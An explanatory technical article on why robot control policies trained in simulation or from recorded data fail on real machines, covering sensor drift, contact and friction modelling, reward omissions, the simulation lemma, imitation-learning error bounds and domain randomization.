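# Sim-to-real failures in robot learning: sensor drift, changing contact and incomplete rewards

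## How robots learn from simulation and recorded data, and what differs in use

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers use it for walking robots, drones and robot arms because a simulated robot is cheap, runs faster than real time and can fall repeatedly without damage. Many of these programs work on the real machine. Others fail there, as do some programs trained on recordings of earlier robot operation. Three causes are easy to miss before a robot goes into use: its sensors drift out of calibration, friction and contact differ from training or change with wear, and the score used in training omits a failure that the robot's users care about.

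A *policy* is the learned program, now usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into motor commands. A *simulator* computes how the robot and its surroundings would move under those commands and what the sensors would read. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the policy does at each step, for example by adding points for forward speed and subtracting points for energy use. A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy, in simulation or on a robot.

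*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout as a loop in which sensors measure the body and its surroundings, the policy selects an action, controllers turn the action into motor commands, the body moves, and the next readings provide evidence of what the movement did. An early error therefore changes everything the policy observes afterwards. The parts of the loop also run at different speeds. In the drone example in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, the flight controller runs at around 200 cycles a second, and the motion sensors may deliver 1,000 readings a second. A single observation given to the policy often combines measurements taken at different times.

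### Two ways to train a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy starts out close to random and improves by trial and error. In the 2026 lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi describes the usual method. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot run in parallel, over varied terrain and under random pushes. A learning algorithm then raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward, and the copies run again. After enough rounds, the engineers load the policy onto the real robot. Shi lists speed and safety as advantages of simulation, and adds that the simulator, unlike a physical laboratory, holds the true value of every quantity, including those the real robot has no sensor for.

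He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, date the drop in training time to around 2021, when the simulator Isaac Gym moved both physics and learning onto one graphics processor and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier set-ups. By 2022, researchers could train the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the policy worked on the real robot.

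The other approach uses *logged data*, which are recordings of earlier robot operation or of people demonstrating a task. Such data take a lot of time and equipment to collect. He and Xu give the example of RT-1, a policy whose builders needed 17 months and 13 robots to gather about 130,000 demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning trains a model on the recordings to predict the action the demonstrator took, given what the robot observed at that instant. Nobody has to write a reward, which *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source library for robot learning, lists as an advantage. The method's weakness is that each action affects what the robot observes next. A small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there, so the next error is likely to be larger.

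Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only from recordings with rewards attached. The algorithm searches for the policy that would collect the most reward, so it can learn from clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Because it can't test new actions, it easily overrates those that the recordings don't contain. Practical methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data.

Training on logged data needs no simulator, but training and use still differ because the data reflects the robot's state on the day of recording, including its calibration and the rubber on its gripper.

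### The decision process and its gaps

The standard formal model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the policy receives only sensor readings that depend on the state, not the state itself. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write the process as $M = (S, A, T, R, Z, O, \gamma)$. For an arm that puts a cup on a shelf, the symbols stand for the following.

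| Symbol | Name | In the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states | true positions and speeds of arm and cup, the cup's weight, the friction at the fingertips |
| $A$ | actions | commands to the joints and the gripper |
| $T$ | transition model | how arm and cup move next, given the present state and command |
| $R$ | reward | points for bringing the cup closer to the shelf |
| $Z$ | observations | joint-angle readings and camera images |
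| $O$ | observation model | what the sensors read in a given state |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks later rewards |

The policy $\pi$ acts on a *belief* $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past readings and actions. (In practice engineers often substitute a compact summary of the raw sensor data.) Its score in an environment $M$ is the expected discounted return over a rollout of $H$ steps:

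$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

A simulator has its own $T$ and $O$, which approximate those of the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated process $M_s$ and the real one $M_r$ the *reality gap*, and give it two main parts, the dynamics gap and the perception gap:

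$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim M_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\left[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The first formula averages the difference between the simulator's prediction of the next state and the real next state, over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. The second does the same for sensor readings.

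The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy. It is the difference between that policy's two scores:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{M_s}(\pi) - J_{M_r}(\pi)|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making this performance gap small. Taken literally, that aim is too weak, because a policy that drops the cup every time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. The gap has to be considered alongside the policy's real-world score.

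The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that develops robot controllers through random variation and selection. It dates back at least to *Noise and The Reality Gap*, a 1995 paper by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey. They tested whether controllers evolved in simulation would work on the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. A few years earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned that programs that ran well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

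The Khepera experiments also showed that a policy can come to depend on a simulator's errors. Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and with twice as much. One noise-free controller circled the simulated arena endlessly by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the controller was in effect blind on one side, it ran into things. A light-seeking controller evolved with doubled noise needed the extra noise to drive forward, and on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side. The experimenters judged by eye how closely simulated and real behaviour matched, and scored the match out of ten. At the measured noise level the averages on the two tasks were 8 and 7.8, and at the other levels they lay between 5.4 and 6.8.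 The two failures are clear without statistics, but the averages are suggestive at best, because they come from five runs per condition and a subjective scale.

Even with better physics engines, simulated robots can still exploit errors in the simulation. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, describe robots that "explode" by breaking their own joint constraints, which sends the main body off at high speed and earns a good score.

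A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, however. Aljalbout and colleagues say that an exact copy of the real dynamics and sensors is neither achievable nor required, as long as the policy is robust to the differences. Some of the clearest evidence comes from older experiments. When Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis took the controller that scored best in simulation and ran it on a real four-legged robot, its score differed from the simulated one by more than 100%. The difference was under 10% for high-scoring controllers that their algorithm had also selected for predicted transfer. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) maps simulated and real scores for a family of walking controllers with two adjustable parameters. The two maps look very different, but many settings produce good walking in both simulation and reality.

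Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, went furthest in this direction. In a T-shaped maze, a Khepera robot had to remember the side on which a light had shone and turn that way at the junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, modelled a straight corridor and then placed the robot in a second corridor at a right angle to the first, without modelling the junction itself. Wherever the simulated walls differed from the real maze, the sensor readings varied at random from trial to trial, so no controller could score reliably by using those readings. The controllers that did score reliably in simulation also performed robustly in the real maze.

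In these cases, a policy can be insensitive to simulator errors in two ways. It can avoid the situations that the simulator gets wrong, or it can correct itself as it acts, so that modest errors have little effect. The dynamics gap partly reflects the first kind of insensitivity, because its formula averages over the states and actions that occur on the robot. There are mathematical bounds on how much a given model error can reduce return, but they describe the worst case, and a well-chosen policy may lose much less.

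### Sensor drift, changed contact and reward omission in this notation

Sensor drift changes $O$. The cup is in the same place, but the sensor readings no longer match those the policy learned from. A change in contact alters $T$, so the same command in the same position makes the cup slip where it used to stick. Shi separates two ways a simulator can get $T$ wrong. It can use the wrong value for something it models, such as mass or friction, or it can leave out the effect entirely.

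$O$ and $T$ are harder to separate on a robot than in theory, because one fault can appear in both models. If a joint sensor's zero is wrong by one degree and the arm's built-in position controller relies on that sensor, the policy gets a false reading and the arm also moves to the wrong place.

A reward omission is a flaw in the reward function $R$. Engineers train on a *reward proxy*, a score that a computer can calculate, in place of what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place, and they point out that cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. A reward based only on the cup's final position will train the robot to shelve dirty cups. A perfect simulator, with $T_{\text{sim}} = T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{sim}} = O_{\text{real}}$, would not fix this. The dynamics, perception and performance gaps would all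 be zero, because the robot would receive full reward for shelving dirty cups in simulation and behave the same way in a real kitchen.

This differs from a problem that Aljalbout and colleagues list under system design, where the simulated reward uses information, such as exact collisions, that the real robot can't measure. In that case the simulated and real rewards disagree, and comparing scores may reveal the problem, whereas an omission is an error in both rewards. Behaviour cloning has a similar omission. Its training score measures closeness to the demonstrator's actions and, in its simplest form, counts a two-millimetre error the same in open air as at the edge of the shelf.

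The formulas also treat $T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ as fixed, but on a working robot they change over time. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how wear changes stiffness and backlash (the play in a gear train), and how temperature affects both motors and sensors. The motors' maximum torque falls as the battery's voltage drops, and that voltage depends on load, temperature and the battery's age. If a policy passes every trial at launch, that shows only that it copes with $T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$ as they were then. By contrast, anything missing from the reward is missing from the start, though it may go unnoticed for months.

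Sensor error itself comes in forms that affect a policy quite differently. If $h(s_t)$ is the correct reading in state $s_t$, a simple model of the actual reading is

$$z_t = h(s_t) + j_t + c + d_t$$

*Jitter*, $j_t$, takes a fresh random value at each reading and averages to zero. An *offset*, $c$, stays constant for a whole run, as with a wrong joint zero. *Drift*, $d_t$, grows or wanders over minutes, days or months. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts jitter to a tenth but does not reduce the offset. On an arm one metre long, a shoulder zero that is off by one degree still puts the hand about 1.7 centimetres out of place. Many simulators add only jitter, as Gaussian noise of fixed size. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators often leave out the drift of inertial measurement units, the sensors from which a robot estimates its own rotation and acceleration.

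### Three remedies

*Domain randomization* trains one policy across many simulated worlds, for which the simulator draws masses, frictions, delays and sensor errors at random. Researchers hope that a policy that works in all of these worlds will also work on the real robot.

*System identification* means measuring the real robot and fitting the simulator's parameters until simulated and recorded motion agree. It corrects wrong values, but it can't add an effect the simulator lacks, because that effect has no parameter to fit.

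In *online adaptation*, the policy infers the current conditions from recent observations while the robot is running and adjusts its behaviour. A common method first trains a "teacher" policy with access to the simulator's true friction and load, then trains a "student" policy to match the teacher using only the readings available on a real robot.

*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes an early system by Grefenstette and Ramsey that ran a simulator continuously on the robot itself. The system kept adjusting the simulator's parameters to match reality, including changes in the robot's sensors and motors, while it evolved new control rules.

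In domain randomization, the simulator can redraw a sensor error at every reading, which produces jitter, or draw it once per rollout, which produces an offset. Jakobi argued for varying conditions between trials as well as during them, because controllers can learn to rely on any noise present in every trial. Neither way of drawing the error reproduces a sensor that drifts over weeks, since a simulated rollout may last twenty seconds.

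All three remedies act on $T$ and $O$, and none corrects $R$. Jakobi argues for reliable transfer on the explicit assumption that the fitness criterion, the counterpart of the reward in evolutionary robotics, "is set up correctly".

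## What theory says about model error and lost performance

Small simulator errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole rollout. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds the difference between a policy's simulated and real return in terms of the simulator's largest single-step error.

### The simulation lemma

Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.99. The discounted return of an endless rollout is then at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. The simulator and the robot use the same reward and differ only in their transition model. The policy reads the true state, so this setup excludes sensor offsets and drift.

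The lemma measures that difference by the *total variation distance* $\varepsilon$, the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If a grasped cup slips with probability 0.003 per step on the robot and 0.002 in the simulator, and nothing else differs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The lemma assumes the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action.

Now let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the policy's simulated and real return over all starting states. After one step, two things contribute to it:

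1. The simulator has sent a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to the wrong states. Returns lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this changes the expected return by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
2. From any given next state, the simulated and real returns can still differ by up to $\Delta$. Discounted by one step, that adds at most $\gamma\Delta$.

Adding the two and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

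$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the bound is 9.9 points out of 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 99, which is almost useless because two returns between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100 steps, and that errors in the reward matter less. A simulated reward that is off by 0.001 at every step shifts the return by at most 0.1. (A reward omission doesn't appear in the formula at all, since it is the same in simulation and in reality.)

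The standard derivation overcounts. It charges a fresh $\varepsilon$ at every step, even for rollouts that have already gone wrong, and over a long run the charges add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the share of probability on which simulator and reality still agree, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

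$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

No better bound can follow from $\varepsilon$ alone, as they show with an example that has only two states. In robot terms, the simulated robot walks forever and earns 1 at each step, while the real one falls with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and never gets up. The difference in return then equals the bound exactly. If the real robot gets up one step after each fall, the same $\varepsilon$ costs far less:

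| One-step error $\varepsilon$ | Standard bound | Tight bound, reached if the robot never gets up | Loss if the robot gets up after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 9.0 |

Total variation is a harsh measure for robots. If the simulator places the cup at 10.0 millimetres and it lands at 10.1, with no randomness in either, the two distributions do not overlap and $\varepsilon$ is 1. For continuous spaces, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer distances such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the predictions are. The derivation above carries over if the return changes by at most $L$ points per millimetre. An error of $w$ millimetres per step then gives a bound of $\gamma L w/(1-\gamma)$, which is again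 9.9 when $L = 1$ and $w = 0.1$. Contact makes $L$ large because a tenth of a millimetre at the edge of the shelf can decide whether the cup stands or falls.

The lemma compares one policy's score in the simulator with its score on the robot. It also implies that choosing the best policy in the simulator, instead of the best policy on the robot, loses at most $2\Delta$ in performance on the robot. The simulator's best policy may score up to $\Delta$ lower on the robot than in the simulator, and the robot's best policy may score up to $\Delta$ lower in the simulator than on the robot, so the simulator can rank it too low. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the tight bound, the maximum loss is about 18 points.

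*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) arrives at the same factor of two and splits the gap into two parts. "Response error" is the simulator's error about the outcome in states that the real system reaches. "State-displacement error" arises because the simulated system reaches different states from the real one.

### Why training favours the simulator's errors

The lemma holds for every policy, however engineers obtained it. In practice, they choose the policy with the highest simulated score, which can be high because the policy is good or because the simulator's errors inflate it.

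Suppose there are 100 candidate policies, each truly worth 50 points. The simulator's scores are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 62.5, although the winning policy is still worth 50. With ten candidates the best score would be about 57.7, and with a thousand about 66.2, so searching more candidates widens the gap between the winner's simulated score and its true value. If we add a cautious policy that is worth 60 and that the simulator scores correctly, at least one of the original hundred will beat it in simulation about nine times in ten, and training will discard the best policy available.

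Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the *simulation optimization bias*. They define it for domain randomization, where training maximises the average score $\hat J_n$ over $n$ randomly drawn worlds $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$:

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

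The first term is the average score in training. The second is the best policy's score over all the worlds that could have been sampled. The bias is never negative, because a policy tuned to the sample does at least as well on that sample as any other policy.

They give the example of a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to fly as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. After a few tries, the setting that looks best leans towards whichever planet happened to come up more often. They prove that the expected bias does not grow as $n$ increases, and they use an estimate of the over-fitting to decide when to stop training. Policies they trained this way, only in simulation, worked on two real devices, one that balances a ball and one that balances a pole on a cart.

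The proof assumes that the real robot is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulated worlds. Drawing more worlds does not remove an error that they all share, such as a friction effect missing from the simulator.

Dann and colleagues deal with simulators that are themselves learned from data. Engineers usually fit these to predict the next state well on average, which the three authors consider the wrong target: a model can be 99% accurate and fail on one crucial transition that the policy learns to visit again and again. They propose to fit the model $\hat M$ against an opponent that searches for the policy with the largest performance gap:

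$$\min_{\hat M} \max_\pi \left|J_M(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi)\right|$$

The opponent's search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward measures the model's one-step error. In continuous-control experiments, the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for policies. It needs new data from the real system wherever the opponent finds large errors, so a physical robot has to perform the movements that the model predicts poorly.

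### How errors compound in behaviour cloning

A cloned policy has no simulator to exploit, but its mistakes accumulate. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\eta$ in the states that the demonstrator visited, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then its expected cost over $H$ steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $H^2\eta$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of $H$.

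*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for why lost performance can grow faster than task length. If a policy errs with probability $\eta$ at each step, its first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\eta(1-\eta)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses all the remaining $H-t+1$ steps of an $H$-step task. With $\eta = 0.001$, it loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 368 steps of a 1,000-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 75 times as large.

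The loss in performance depends heavily on whether the policy can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also consider tasks in which a single mistake reduces performance by at most $u$ if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If the policy's error rate is $\eta$ in the states that it reaches itself, its performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $uH\eta$, which grows only linearly with $H$. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in those states. It runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator for the right action in the states reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. DAgger therefore needs a demonstrator who is available during training and can't be used with recordings alone.

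*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the square of $H$, even one that can question the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, identify three assumptions that are enough to avoid it: the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and the same parameters serve every time step. Cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the demonstrated action a low probability, then needs a number of demonstrations that grows only in proportion to $H$. The earlier lower bound allows a separate rule for each time step, so a recording of step 3 gives no information about what to do at step 4. If demonstrators vary their actions at random, the dependence on the square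 of $H$ returns in the general case. This matters in practice because people who steer a robot by hand do vary their actions.

The results above count how often the policy picks exactly the demonstrated action, but robot actions are continuous. A motor command almost never matches to the last decimal, so $\eta$ is close to 1 and the bounds are too loose to be useful. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with $H$, even if the system damps disturbances both on its own and under the demonstrator's control.

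The argument uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's controller stabilizes its own system but not the other, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which system the learner has. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the recordings well will make one of the two systems unstable, so small errors grow. The result depends on the form of the policy, not the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning.

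In a simulation of one such system, plain cloning performed badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in several passes, did better, and improved again when it committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time ("action chunking"). Sending no commands beat every learned policy in the end, because this system settled down by itself. Simchowitz and co-authors also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines the two remedies in its title as a response to this result. Chunking has a drawback in contact tasks, because the robot ignores its sensors until the chunk is finished and can't react to a slip in the middle.

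Exponential growth is a worst case and does not always occur. Foster and colleagues cloned a walking policy in the simulated Walker2d task, which has continuous actions. With total reward held to the same scale, the reward lost relative to the demonstrator did not grow with the length of the task.

### Why offline reinforcement learning overrates untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning typically estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. It does so by repeating the update

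$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the logged reward and $s'$ the logged next state. The log covers only actions that the robot took, but the maximum runs over all possible actions $a'$. For those that are missing from the log, the network has to guess.

This is again the problem of picking the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose a state has one logged action worth 50 and nine unlogged actions worth 40 each, and the network's estimates for the nine have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the nine estimates averages about 55 and beats the logged action about four times in five. A robot learning by trial would take the overrated action, get a poor result and lower the estimate, but a robot learning from a fixed log can't make that correction. The update also passes the inflated value back to earlier states. An overestimate of 0.1 at every step adds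 up to about 10 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

For logged data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma whose two terms are the error of the learned model and the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. The second term is the reason for *pessimism*, the practice of penalising actions that depart from the log. A strongly pessimistic policy can't improve much on the logged behaviour. Pessimism also doesn't protect against changes in the robot since the data was logged, because even familiar actions then have new results.

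### What domain randomization guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of $N$ possible worlds that share states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition models. Training draws one world at random at the start of each rollout and keeps it fixed until the end. The goal is the policy with the highest average return. The real world is one of the $N$, but nobody knows which. Chen and colleagues compare the policy's real return with that of the best policy for the real world. This is a stricter test than the performance gap, since a policy that always drops the cup, in simulation and in reality, can have a small gap but fails this one.

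Memory is essential to their result. Consider two floors, one with good grip and one slippery, and two gaits. The first gait earns 1 point per step on the good floor and nothing on the slippery one, and the second gait does the reverse. If the current observation doesn't reveal the floor, a policy without memory averages 500 points over 1,000 steps, whether it uses one gait throughout or mixes the two. A policy with memory can try one gait for a step, detect whether the foot slipped, and use the gait that works for the remaining steps, which averages 999.5 points.

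The proof generalises this by comparing the policy from domain randomization with a hand-built policy that first tries the most informative actions, rules out the worlds that don't fit the results, and then acts well in whatever world is left. If the hand-built policy never loses more than $C$ in any world, its losses over all $N$ worlds sum to at most $NC$. The policy from domain randomization has an average return at least as high, so its losses also sum to at most $NC$. Its loss in the real world is one of the terms in that sum, so it can't exceed $NC$.

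From this Chen and colleagues derive a loss over $H$ steps of at most the order of

$$D\sqrt{N^3 H \log(NH)}$$

where $D$ is the time it takes, on average and with the best policy for the purpose, to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The loss per step shrinks towards zero as rollouts get longer. If any two of the worlds differ clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows only with the cube of $\log H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, have since tightened this to $\log H$ itself. In the general case, Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy there are sets of worlds in which it loses at least the order of $\sqrt{DNH}$.

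The guarantee has conditions that a robot can easily violate. $D$ must be finite, so the robot has to be able to return from any state it reaches. A robot that snaps its own gripper can't, and the loss can then be proportional to $H$, the worst possible case. The real world must also belong to the set. Where engineers randomize over continuous ranges, a reasonable share of the draws has to fall close to the real robot, because the main term of the bound is divided by that share. With uniform draws, if the friction range becomes ten times as wide, only a tenth as many draws fall near the true value, and this term becomes ten times as large.

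Fickinger and colleagues study narrowing the ranges by fitting the distribution of simulator parameters to logged data from the real robot before training. They prove that the fit converges to the true parameters as the data grow, provided that different parameters would produce different data. This condition often fails. For example, if a cup has stood on a tray tilted by 10 degrees and never slid, simple friction theory implies a friction coefficient of at least 0.18, and every higher value explains the recordings equally well. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the fit converges only to the set of parameters that explain the data equally well.

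### Wrong values and missing effects

Shi separates simulator errors into *parametric* errors, where a value is wrong, and *structural* errors, where an effect is missing. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace the reality gap to inaccurate parameters, omitted physical effects, and solvers dividing time into steps. Only the first of these is parametric. They add that a simulator is still an approximation even when its parameters have been identified very accurately.

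Even a wide range of simulator parameters may not cover a structural error. Suppose a motor's friction torque is 2 newton-metres when the joint moves slowly and 1 when it moves fast, while the simulator uses a single constant. System identification might give 1.5, which is wrong at both speeds. Randomizing the constant between 1 and 2 includes both true values, but no simulated rollout contains both. Memory can even do harm here, because a policy that has learned to infer the friction will estimate 2 during a slow approach and then push too hard once the joint speeds up.

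Fickinger and colleagues' theory covers the case where the real system lies outside the set. The fit still converges to the parameters that best explain the recorded movements, but those parameters are not guaranteed to suit the movements of a newly trained policy.

The direct fix is to add the missing effect to the simulator. In a 2018 experiment described by He and Xu, randomizing the dynamics of a simulated four-legged robot was not enough. The policy transferred only after the researchers improved the motor model and randomized just the remaining uncertainty. Another option is to push the simulated robot with random forces at every step, which roughly approximates whatever the simulator lacks. None of the guarantees above covers effects that these forces fail to imitate.

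Wear can be either kind of error. Chen and colleagues assume that the world stays fixed for a whole rollout. A gripper pad that gets slightly smoother from day to day stays within the set while its friction is in the range. A motor that heats up and weakens during one long rollout is outside the set unless the simulator models the change, even if the motor's strength is in the range at every moment.

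### Average-case and worst-case training

Standard domain randomization maximises average performance over worlds, so it can produce a policy that fails completely in one of them. Suppose one policy earns 90 points in each of 100 worlds, and another earns 92 in 99 of them and zero in the last. The second has the higher average, 91.08, so training selects it. If the hundredth world is a wet floor, the robot fails every time the floor is wet. This is also why the proof above has to multiply $C$ by $N$.

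Worst-case training instead looks for the policy whose *lowest* return over the set is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi} J(\pi,\xi)$$

It would choose the policy that earns 90 everywhere. In practice an adversary, often a second learned policy, searches for the most damaging conditions while the first policy trains. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues warn that an adversary without limits can always create conditions in which no policy could succeed, leaving nothing to learn. They describe a compromise, which is to maximise a low quantile of the return. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer In Continuous Domain With Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical analysis of a popular adversarial method, covering linear systems with Gaussian noise in which the policy sees only part of the state.

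Worst-case training protects only against worlds in the set, and when there is a hard safety limit, it can matter that the real world lies even slightly outside. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example with a fixed limit on some harmful quantity. All the simulated worlds are arbitrarily close to the real one, yet the policy from domain randomization breaks the limit in reality. The action with the highest reward exceeds the limit only in the real environment, and plain domain randomization can't learn the only safe alternative. The simulation lemma applies to the harmful quantity as well as to reward, so a tiny mismatch causes only a tiny overrun. That hardly matters for a soft limit such as average energy use, but it does matter when the limit is the force that cracks a glass. The usual precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one.

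### What the bounds leave open

To use the simulation lemma on a real robot, an engineer would need to know the largest one-step error over every state and action. No finite set of measurements can determine that error, and the worst errors are likely to occur during impacts and slips, which are hard to measure.

The guarantees for domain randomization are also informative only for very long runs. With 100 worlds, and ignoring $D$, the logarithm and all constants, $\sqrt{N^3H}$ is smaller than $H$ only beyond a million steps, or more than five and a half hours of uninterrupted operation at 50 steps a second. For shorter runs, the bound allows a total loss. Chen and colleagues state that they study long horizons, and their results are best read as an explanation of why randomization with memory *can* work.

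Engineers also can't use the bounds to decide which error to fix first. The bounds combine errors in friction, mass and motor delay into one number, although in the table above the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 lowers performance by either 1 point or nearly 50, depending on whether the robot can get up. A small friction error may ruin a grasp, while a much larger one may be harmless when the arm is moving through open air. The actual loss can also be far below the bound. Jakobi's simulator for the T-shaped maze didn't model the junction at all, so its one-step error there was enormous and the lemma would have given no useful bound, but the controllers still turned the right way in the real maze.

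## Measurements of simulated contact against physical contact

Researchers can measure part of a simulator's one-step error directly by throwing, pushing or pressing a real object, repeating the motion in the simulator and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons concern contact, because common simulators compute free motion in much the same way and differ mainly in how they treat bodies that touch.

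### The laws of contact

When a cup stands on a shelf, each contact point has a force $N$ perpendicular to the surface, a friction force $F$ along it, a speed $v_n$ at which the surfaces separate, and a sliding velocity $v_t$. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three laws for rigid bodies in contact.

The *Signorini condition* is that bodies push but do not pull:

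$$N \ge 0, \qquad v_n \ge 0, \qquad N\,v_n = 0$$

The shelf can push the cup up but can't pull it down, the cup can't sink into the shelf, and the force between them is zero once they separate.

*Coulomb's law* limits friction to a fixed multiple of the perpendicular force, $|F| \le \mu N$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If the cup weighs 4 newtons and $\mu$ is 0.5, a sideways push of less than 2 newtons does not move it.

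The *maximum dissipation principle* covers the sliding cup. Friction then takes its largest possible value and points against the motion:

$$F = -\mu N \frac{v_t}{|v_t|}$$

At each contact, the surfaces stick, slide or separate. A simulator has to determine which, but the answer depends on the velocities at the end of the time step, and those depend on the forces it is computing. With several contact points, different sets of forces can also produce the same motion. Because the combined problem (a "nonlinear complementarity problem") has no fast, reliable general solution, and training a policy can take billions of simulation steps, most simulators solve an easier problem.

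### How friction sets the grip force

Suppose two fingers press on opposite vertical sides of an object of mass $m$, each with force $N$. Only friction holds the object up, and each finger supplies at most $\mu N$. The object stays in place if

$$2\mu N \ge mg \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

For 1 kilogram, each finger needs 9.8 newtons at $\mu = 0.5$ and 12.3 newtons at $\mu = 0.4$.

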